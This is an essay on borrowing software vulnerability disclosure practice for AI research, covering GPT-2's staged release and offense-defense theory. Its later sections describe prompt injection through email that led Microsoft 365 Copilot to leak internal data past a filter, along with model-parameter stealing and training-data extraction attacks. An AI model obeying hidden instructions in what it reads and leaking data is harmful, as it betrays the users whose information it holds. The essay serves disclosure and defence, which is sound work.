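# Software vulnerability disclosure as a model for publishing AI research, and where it fails

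## How are software flaws disclosed, and how did AI researchers come to borrow the practice?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way of handling a newly found software security flaw. The finder privately tells the company or project that maintains the product, and publishes the details only once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating who receives it, and disclosing the flaw and its remedy to others, including the public. Governments have written the practice into law. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt CVD (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

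Since about 2018, AI researchers have drawn on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to decide how to handle results that could help someone do harm. Some of these results are ordinary bugs, but others are closer to scientific discoveries, such as a demonstration that a program can write passable fake news, which no company can patch. How well CVD suits such discoveries depends on why it works for bugs.

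### One bug, from discovery to patch

A researcher tests PaperView, a hypothetical free PDF reader, by feeding it thousands of malformed files. One file, which has an extremely long title, makes the program write to memory it should not touch. An attacker could craft a similar file to run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. The bug is therefore a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a particular piece of software that lets someone break its security. The researcher then builds a file that reliably uses the bug to run a command, but the command only starts the calculator. Her file is an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and it will convince a sceptical reader that the danger is real. PaperView's developers don't know about the flaw yet. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the defenders have had zero days to prepare.

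On 2 March she sends the file and a written explanation to PaperView's security address. The volunteers who read it are the vendor, a term for any company or project that maintains a product and can change it. CERT/CC divides the life of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The volunteers validate her report by reproducing the crash, then put the bug at the top of their queue. To rank bugs, maintainers can use the CVSS score, the standard measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 10.

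From now until publication the finding is under embargo, so that only the people preparing a fix know of it. They write the patch, the change that removes the vulnerability, in a private copy of the code, because a public copy would reveal the bug to anyone reading it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for volunteer maintainers like these, advises them to set up the private workspace in advance, along with an embargo list of outsiders who need early warning. PaperView's list would include the makers of Linux distributions, who ship the program to their own users.

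Under the same guide, maintainers find a contact who can assign a CVE number. CVE is the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own identifier. MITRE, an American non-profit, manages it and authorises other organisations to issue identifiers within their own scope. According to Cattell and colleagues, a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also includes the affected product under a standard name, the type of weakness, and the CVSS score. An administrator who looks after four hundred programs can then check automatically whether PaperView's bug affects any of them.

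On 20 April PaperView releases the patched version with a short advisory and the CVE identifier. A patch protects users only after they install it, so the researcher waits another 30 days and publishes her technical account on 20 May. If the maintainers had delayed, she would have published on 31 May, 90 days after her report, even without a patch.

### Why there is a deadline

Both intervals come from Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and the longer one settles an old dispute between researchers and vendors. In the 1980s and 1990s, vendors who received a private report often did nothing about it for months, and some responded with legal threats. Customers could not complain about a bug they had never heard of, so vendors had little reason to hurry. In frustration, many researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing all the details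 at once, often with a working exploit, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This got bugs fixed, but it also gave attackers the details at the same time as the vendor and left users with no defence until the vendor released a fix.

CVD combines private reporting from one camp with the threat of publication from the other. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988. It acts as a go-between when a researcher cannot find the right contact, when a vendor does not answer, or when several vendors share the flawed code and have to agree on a disclosure date. Cattell and colleagues note that following the procedure also gives researchers some legal cover, because it is evidence of good faith.

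A deadline puts pressure on vendors who would rather delay a fix. Project Zero (2019) states its terms in its first message to the vendor. If the vendor ships a fix within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days end. In July 2025, the team began a trial to add pressure earlier in the process. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publicly name the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of each report.

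### What the bargain relies on

This process requires patience from the researcher and speed from the vendor. It benefits users only under certain conditions, five of which PaperView met.

1. A vendor exists. The researcher knew where to write, and the people at that address could change the program.
2. A fix is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the vulnerability completely.
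3. The fix reaches users. Much software now updates itself over the internet, and a repair to a website takes effect for every visitor at once. Where the people running the software have no way to act, CERT/CC warns, knowledge of the flaw can favour the attacker.
4. Others may find the bug anyway. If nobody else could ever find it, the researcher could protect users by saying nothing. But rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else, is a live possibility. Shevlane and Dafoe's reason is that software has a constant supply of vulnerabilities and that finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.
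5. The finding matters less once the vendor has fixed it. A year later the calculator file works only against people who never updated. The embargo can therefore be short, and the published details can teach other programmers at little cost.

Plenty of software doesn't meet all of these conditions. A cheap router whose maker has gone out of business fails the first three. But the conditions hold often enough to make CVD a sensible default for software.

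### The idea reaches AI

The borrowing can be traced fairly clearly to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018), which surveyed how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. One of its four main recommendations was to find fields with mature methods for handling research that can be used for good or harm, with computer security given as an example, and to import those methods "where applicable".

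*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed borrowing from software disclosure in two ways. The first concerned weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Under the heading "Responsible 'AI 0-Day' Disclosure", it asked whether AI researchers should adopt a norm of reporting flaws privately, and listed the unresolved questions: whom to notify, how long to wait, and what would serve as a patch. It also asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private notice unnecessary.

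The other use of the practice concerned research results in general. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some AI papers should be delayed or not published at all, again citing the precedent of exploits kept private until developers have had a chance to fix the flaw. They imagined institutions that would hold back a result until safety measures existed, while still crediting the researcher for having been first. This is a much larger step. A weakness in a face-recognition system has an owner who can work on it, but a new technique for imitating voices does not, and it may be unclear who should develop the safety measures that would allow publication. Brundage and colleagues also stressed the benefits of openness, warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who applied responsible disclosure to AI to explain their reasons publicly.

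A year later OpenAI tried the practice with a language model named GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. Three of the 2018 authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were among the seven people who signed the post. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code "as an experiment in responsible disclosure", the older name for CVD. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam at scale. OpenAI wrote that it was not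 sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the work. It aimed to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

One day later, fast.ai published a reply that also used computer security terms, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for releasing the model without claiming to settle the question. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed some of those involved, found that OpenAI's critics drew on computer security at least as heavily as OpenAI did; Rowan Zellers and Richard Socher, whose teams built their own text generators, both used its terms to defend open release.

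OpenAI then let the model out in four steps, which it called staged release.

| 2019 | Size released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for work on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, and a first technical report |
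| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and the final report |

OpenAI's first posts gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Between the stages of the release, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research partners. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistics could detect its output. The partners somewhat resembled an embargo list, except that they were mostly measuring the problem rather than preparing a fix.

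### Two students and fifty thousand dollars

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Later that month one group, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University and two colleagues, published theirs. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no previous experience in language modelling. The group adapted the code of Grover, the text generator by Zellers's team, to GPT-2's training objective and rebuilt the missing dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had provided. On most test sets the model predicted text about as well as the original. The group justified publishing it by arguing that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown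 it was not.

Gokaslan raised a second objection in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe. He asked why GPT-2's release should be delayed for many months when disclosure delays in software often last only about a month. The comparison assumes that the two delays serve the same purpose. A software embargo lasts as long as it takes to write a patch, and nobody was writing one for GPT-2. One could conclude equally well that the delay should have been shorter or that a month was the wrong standard for it.

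Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would release his own replica of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. OpenAI's final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), covers both his case and the Brown release. Copying has since become far cheaper. By May 2024, it was possible to retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 by following a published recipe (Willison, 2024).

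### What OpenAI reported at the end

When OpenAI released the full model, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, including some with a history of organising disinformation. They found people with little technical understanding discussing misuse, but no sign of anyone writing code for it, and they attributed the discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. This is thin evidence about whether the delay worked. Watching forums is a poor way to detect misuse by intelligence services or organised crime, as the researchers acknowledged, and one would expect little sign of misuse over those nine months whether the delay had worked or GPT-2 was not much use to spammers.

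The closest equivalent to a patch was OpenAI's detector, which could identify text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI considered that rate too low for the detector to be relied on alone; in August it had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9%. The detector's origins also support Cohen's argument in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI built the detector on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, and according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the students' copy of the withheld dataset had been instrumental in developing RoBERTa.

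Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because the smaller models were already out and motivated people could replicate the rest. They had largely been unable to learn how far other groups had got with their replications, and they left open how to decide whom to alert if misuse appeared. Opinions of the exercise differed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, another of the 2018 authors, called it "a useful experiment" in the same MIT Technology Review article, mainly because it had made the field argue about publication at all.

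### Four kinds of finding

By the end of 2019, AI researchers were using the word "disclosure" for quite different things. Four kinds of finding need to be distinguished.

A bug in the software around a model is an ordinary software vulnerability. For example, Cattell and colleagues cite CVE entries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries that programmers use to build and run models. The PaperView procedure applies to such bugs unchanged.

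An AI flaw is a defect in a particular AI model or product that its developer could in principle correct. Because the flaw lies in what the model has learned, correcting it may mean retraining the model rather than changing a line of code. For example, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector, which was based on machine learning. CERT/CC published a note on the flaw, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

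An attack that works on many models exploits something they have in common. The classic case is the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. An image altered to fool one classifier will often fool others that different developers trained separately. Each developer can try to harden its own model, but none can fix the weakness for everyone.

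A capability finding shows that AI can do something hazardous, whichever product someone uses. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which a fraudster could use to impersonate a relative or an employer. The company Lyrebird was then preparing to offer such software as a service. Lyrebird could have refused suspicious customers, but that would not have stopped others from building the same thing. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 also concerned a capability, since the model was doing what OpenAI had trained it to do.

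## When does publishing a weakness help defenders more than attackers?

The five conditions that PaperView met explain why private reporting followed by publication works for software. A capability finding such as voice imitation fails most of them, so its discoverer needs a more general way to decide whether to publish. Scholars of law and of terrorism had already worked on one, comparing how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps everyone else prevent it.

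### Open code and hidden mines

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University and a former privacy adviser in the Clinton administration, reconciled two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere. Programmers say that there is "no security through obscurity", because a design that many outsiders inspect ends up stronger. People in the Second World War were warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire reconciled the two by sorting disclosures on a grid. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, one axis is how much disclosure would alert attackers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it would improve the defence, by teaching defenders how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it.

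Swire uses open-source software as his model of a case where disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the military as the reverse. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise him, an army keeps the location of its land mines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders. An army can also warn its own soldiers privately, because it knows who they are and can give them orders, whereas a software project cannot identify most of its users or give them orders. The other two squares of the grid are "Information Sharing", where disclosure helps both sides a great deal, and "Public Domain", where it changes little for either. PaperView's unpatched bug would fall under Information Sharing, and an embargo is a way to give defenders most of the benefit before disclosure helps attackers.

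Attackers can also try more often against software than against a minefield. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire's early draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but his companions will walk round it and may tell others where it is, so the secret protects the path against the first visitor and hardly anyone after that. Attackers can test a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly with little effort and share what they learn. The defender therefore gains little by hiding the design and hides only the passwords. A concealed camera stays useful for longer, because an intruder can walk past it every night without noticing it.

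Swire's argument applies only partly to AI. A company that hides how its chatbot filters requests is in the same position as the firewall's owner, since anyone can keep trying new phrasings. But Swire was writing about defenders who hide their own defences, whereas a researcher who withholds a capability finding is hiding a method of attack. Even extensive probing of someone else's defences may not reveal that method.

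Swire doubted that the open-source case held as widely as its advocates claimed. The case assumes that disclosure barely helps attackers, that it leads to better-designed defences, and that it spreads those defences to third parties. In practice, at least one of these assumptions often fails. In his draft, Swire compared the first to the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect everything anyone knows. Adam Shostack, a security writer, replied in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) and a companion post that this comparison overstated what the open-source case requires. He argued that information moves through public, restricted and underground markets, and that attackers need only already know the relevant part for the first assumption to hold.

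### A race to find weak spots

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials restricted a lot of information because they feared terrorists might use it. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) examined when such restrictions make sense, and distinguished three types of information. Organisational information concerns how terrorist groups work. General information, such as data on fibre-optic networks, serves science or good government but also lets an analyst work out weak spots that nobody had noticed. Target-specific information describes a weak spot that the government already knows about.

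Shapiro and Siegel modelled the release of general information as a race. In each period, the government looks for weak spots to protect and a terrorist group looks for weak spots to attack. The more the government publishes, the faster both find them. By searching longer, the group may find a better target, but it has to keep people in the field while the government closes gaps. At some point it stops and attacks the best target it has found. If the government finds and fixes weak spots much faster than the group finds them, a long search isn't worthwhile for the group, so it attacks early and seldom hits anything valuable. If the group is much faster, any release is a mistake. Between these extremes, the government benefits more from release the larger its speed advantage.

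Shapiro and Siegel expect the government usually to have the lead because its side in the model includes every outside analyst who might help. Their example is US-VISIT, the fingerprint system at American borders, which Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja studied using performance data that a federal agency had put on its website. They found that a terrorist could get past the system by reducing the quality of his fingerprints, and that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would largely solve the problem. The programme began adopting a version of the fix. Its managers had never considered this kind of cheating, so they would not have known which experts to consult in private. An embargo list is limited in the same way, because it reaches only the people someone thought to include.

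Publishing information about a specific target makes attackers more likely to know about it, but may also make an attack less likely to succeed. The expected loss depends on the product of the two probabilities. Shapiro and Siegel give two examples, to which invented percentages are added here. Suppose that in both cases publication would cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 20%. In the first, tank cars of volatile chemicals pass within blocks of the US Capitol, where anyone can see them. If publication raises the chance that terrorists know of this target from 60% to 90%, the chance of a successful attack falls from 30% to 18%. In the second, hypothetical case, the swabs used at airports miss a certain class of explosives, which an outsider could learn only through substantial research. If publication raises the chance that terrorists know this from 10% to 90%, the chance of a successful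 attack rises from 5% to 18%. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that the chemical shipments are the better candidate for disclosure.

Publication can also push the owner of a target to act. According to Shapiro and Siegel, power companies became serious about stockpiling spare transformers only after many articles had described the shortage. Software researchers likewise argue that embarrassment pushes vendors to act, although *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* reports no good empirical data for such an effect. When Wein and Yifan Liu found weaknesses in how the American milk supply was protected against poisoning, they followed something close to CVD, briefing government and industry months before publishing. The Department of Health and Human Services still tried, without success, to block the paper. Shapiro and Siegel infer that officials must have known the industry had not fixed the problem.

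*Protecting Sensitive Information* disagrees, objecting that openly published risk assessments and imaginative attack scenarios are useful to terrorists. It recommends voluntary restraint as an alternative to formal limits on speech. Shapiro and Siegel's model does not rule this out, because its results depend on whether attackers or defenders are better at searching for weaknesses. They have a more practical worry about officials' motives. Of 186 homeland security officials they surveyed, 53% thought a political backlash "very likely" if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. An official who expects a backlash has a reason to withhold information even when releasing it would make the public safer.

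### The questions for each side

Shevlane and Dafoe cite both works and break the comparison into separate questions. They meant these questions to apply to a field, a line of research or a single paper.

Publishing a weakness helps attackers less if they would have learned of it anyway, either by discovering it themselves or from other attackers who did. Attackers who are among the world's best in the subject learn little from publication. But if the only people with the skill and equipment to produce a result would never misuse it, publication may make it available to attackers for the first time.

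Even a new result does no harm unless attackers can use it. They have to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be a few commands or an entire laboratory. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a forger can learn what to avoid from a description of how a detector works.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". It extends to people with almost no skill when ready-made exploit code is published, and to very capable attackers when only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery. In an AI release, the scientific idea helps skilled groups that had not quite reached it, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one. By this reasoning, OpenAI's delay of the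 full GPT-2 mainly affected people who lacked about $50,000 worth of computing, and would hardly have slowed an intelligence service.

Publishing a weakness helps defenders most when they don't already know about it and can do something about it. A vendor that receives a report of one hidden bug among thousands learns exactly where to look. But when a technology has a single obvious misuse, the people who would have to prevent it probably know about it already, and another warning adds little. Defenders must also be able to act on what they learn, as the volunteers at PaperView could.

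Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, and whether an effective one exists. A superficial flaw is easier to remove than one built into the way a system works. Detecting an attack may be enough if detection stops or deters it, but some attacks are too powerful for any defence. Finally, someone has to spread the solution, and solutions such as new locks or social habits require many people to act.

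Publishing a flaw can do more good or more harm when the target is important, so a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing several forms of release, such as publishing the idea without the code, or putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those first.

### Four findings compared

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with three other fields. A browser bug can stand for the software case.

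| Finding | What defenders can do with it | What spreading the defence takes | Who gains, and the deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in a web browser | Write a patch, often within weeks, that removes the bug completely | An automatic update | Defenders, once the vendor has had time to prepare: the fix is cheap and complete |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Give up master keys | Replacing locks by hand, building by building | Much less favourable to defenders than the bug: the cost of spreading the defence |
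| A result that helps someone make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible | Supplying it to the people at risk | Attackers, if no vaccine or treatment is in reach: whether a solution exists |
| Methods of enriching uranium, in the 1960s | Almost nothing | There is no adequate defence to spread | Attackers: no solution exists, and the knowledge does not help with the few partial ones |

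Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings have locks that a single master key opens. In 2003, Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way for someone with an ordinary key to one door to work out the master. He wrote that there was no simple and complete countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Each side was following the habits of its own trade, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that such habits contain unstated answers to the questions above. To say that disclosure lets users "make decisions for themselves" assumes that they have a decent option, which a hotel with a thousand rooms may not. Still, publication did help some defenders, since a laboratory with six doors and something valuable behind them could replace its locks that week.

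Whether publishing pathogen research helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on the result. Shevlane and Dafoe use HIV, which still has no vaccine, to show that there may be no defence against a virus that people know how to make. Shapiro and Siegel use disease research to argue for openness: published genomes can help drug companies develop vaccines for new strains faster, and every vaccine frees money that a government would have spent stockpiling medicines. The two positions are compatible, because publishing helps defenders more when the result speeds up work on a treatment more than work on a weapon. Biologists cannot always separate the dangerous part of a result from the useful part.

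Publishing research on uranium enrichment would almost certainly help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine it being published in the 1960s, when it would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. Basic facts about the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, would help people plan shelters, but a centrifuge blueprint would not. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a country with its own bomb can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but that kind of defence requires having the weapon.

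### The verdict on AI

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis of AI "preliminary and non-comprehensive". They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps "in a significant fraction of cases", and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They don't claim that most AI papers do more harm than good.

The conclusion depends mainly on how hard defence is, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Many researchers hoped that detection would make up for this, since a model that generates fake text can also help to recognise it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that an attacker who has the detector can use it to filter out the fakes it catches. When Grover's developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the developers retrained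 it on many articles that had passed the filter. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a working detector may be impractical. To catch a faked voice on the telephone, someone might have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms.

The evidence is weaker on who would have the knowledge anyway. Some governments probably employ people who could reproduce text-generation research. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that all potential wrongdoers matter, not only the most capable, and that many who could rebuild a model from a paper could not have had its original idea. Among defenders, a company such as Facebook employs enough AI researchers that it might well have reached the idea without the paper, which reduces the benefit of publishing. This is a plausible guess about large platforms, but it fits poorly when the defender is a local newspaper or a family answering the telephone,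 although those defenders could not do much with a technical paper either.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave every benefit of publication other than security out of their analysis. They list economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation among scientists and civilian involvement in research as other benefits, and add that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing. A paper could make misuse somewhat easier and still be well worth publishing, so a negative result from their analysis is only one input to the decision to publish.

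They also offer no way of measuring anything. There is no common unit for adding "likely" independent discovery to a "costly" defence, and two careful people could answer every question differently. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers needed access to prepare defences. He may have had good reasons to change his mind about the danger, but without a measurement of how much publication helps attackers or defenders, he could argue for it from either premise.

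Swire's grid has the same gap. As Shostack noted, it has high and low rankings but no numbers. For physical security, Roger Johnston of Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a semi-quantitative index in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* to help a finder decide how much to disclose and in what forum. Such an index makes judgements explicit but doesn't replace them with measurements. Direct measurement is possible where attacks leave records. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws by how their finders disclosed them, and reports that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure.

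### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon publish the same result, or that the paper adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside and ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The reason is clearest when several groups have the same result. Each can truthfully say that another would publish it, so it gets published even if they would all have preferred that it not be.

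Suppose that five other groups have the same result, and that each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so a researcher who withholds the result still leaves about a one-in-three chance that it stays private for the year. The 20% also depends partly on what researchers in the field consider acceptable, though people who argue that restraint achieves little usually treat it as fixed. If a norm of restraint lowered each group's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one publishes would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

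GPT-2 gives some support to both sides. Leahy could have published a copy but changed his mind. Still, one group was enough to end the delay. The claim that a single paper adds little has a similar weakness, because later work can change the risk. Some people considered GPT-2 harmless because users could not easily steer what it wrote, but later models soon let users do so, for example by supplying an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to.

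Shevlane and Dafoe count the chance that attackers will discover a result themselves, but exclude the chance that another researcher will publish it. Excluding the second completely is hard to defend, since it makes no difference to a victim whether the attacker found the method or read it in someone else's paper. The distinction makes sense only because scientists might follow a common norm and attackers will not. It doesn't apply to publishers the norm cannot influence, such as a company that has announced its release date or a laboratory in a country with different rules. Other people's plans also determine how much time a delay gives defenders, and software disclosure deadlines are short partly because somebody else may find the same bug. A conference or funder writing rules for a whole field should exclude the chance that others will publish, as Shevlane and Dafoe do. A researcher deciding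 what to do with one finished paper should count the publishers she cannot influence, but not colleagues who are waiting to see what she does.

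## Which AI findings can be handled like software bugs?

An AI flaw is easiest to handle like a software bug when it affects a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a provider's servers. Any fix, even a partial one, can then reach every user at once. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers privately reported at least three flaws in hosted models and later published them.

### Three flaws, from report to publication

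In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that they could steal confidential data from a company by sending an email to one of its employees. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and files to answer questions about them. Instructions hidden in the email could make Copilot gather internal information and pass it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen no clear sign of the theft.

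Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. According to the CVE entry reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April. It later rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, date the full fix to May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research came out on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

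Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. PaperView's researcher had waited 30 days after the patch for users to update, but Aim had no reason to wait. The repair itself was slow. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a flaw, partly because it was so new that the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about it first. That explanation is only partly convincing, because an earlier Copilot flaw took about as long to fix. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, which also began with a malicious email and ended in stolen data, though the victim had to click a link. Researchers discovered it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it in July.

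The second flaw let customers work out some of a commercial model's parameters by sending it ordinary paid queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovering the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They asked OpenAI for permission beforehand and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they also left out of the paper a number that would have revealed the size of a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

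According to their companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December 2023, along with several others that a variant of the attack might affect. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024, and the paper appeared that month. By then another group had independently found the same vulnerability, so the risk of rediscovery, which is one reason to keep software embargoes short, applied here too.

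Several of the same researchers had already used this process for a flaw in ChatGPT. They found that an odd kind of prompt made ChatGPT output text it had memorised during training, including a real email address and phone number. They extracted several megabytes of such text with about $200 of queries. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* 90 days later, on 28 November. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the publicly available models they had studied.

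### What counts as a fix

PaperView's patch corrects the faulty code, so no title of any length can trigger the bug again. The developer of a hosted model can change the interface, filter inputs and outputs, retrain the model, or restrict what the model can do, and some of these remedies are closer to a patch than others.

The extraction attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use two optional features together, so Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces to restrict that combination. According to the companion post, this makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Removing one of the two features would have blocked the attack, and Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered that feature. But customers had legitimate uses for it, such as controlling which words a model may produce, and Google and OpenAI presumably thought that a flaw with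 little immediate consequence did not justify removing it.

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks the suspicious ones. Developers can add one quickly without changing the model, but it only stops what it recognises. When Aim began its work, Microsoft already had a filter meant to catch hidden instructions, and Aim worded its email to get past that filter.

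The ChatGPT case shows why developers may prefer an easier fix to retraining, which changes the model itself. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes patching an exploit from fixing the underlying vulnerability. OpenAI could easily train ChatGPT to refuse the strange prompt used in the attack, or filter the prompt out, but ChatGPT would still have memorised the text, and a completely different prompt might extract it. Blocking one prompt would not have been enough, because Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) present two attacks that recover memorised text in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the peer-reviewed version of the research.

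Developers can also accept that some attacks will get through and limit the damage. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included options to stop Copilot from drawing on external communications in certain contexts. An attacker's email can do no harm if Copilot never reads it, but Copilot may then also miss a customer's email that the user wanted it to find.

### Is a 99% fix a fix?

EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads on someone else's behalf. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

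In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but both methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. He recommends ordinary software limits on what a model can do. For example, a model reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger would. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not have a good use for a language model.

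The defence against SQL injection works every time when programmers apply it correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can correct it and be fully protected again. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, therefore rejects the common argument that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having because no security measure is perfect. Suppose each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. An attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%. The true chance would be lower if the filter caught every variant for the same reason, and higher if the attacker learned from each failure. In either case, the attacker can keep trying, as with Swire's firewall, so stopping 99% of emails is not enough.

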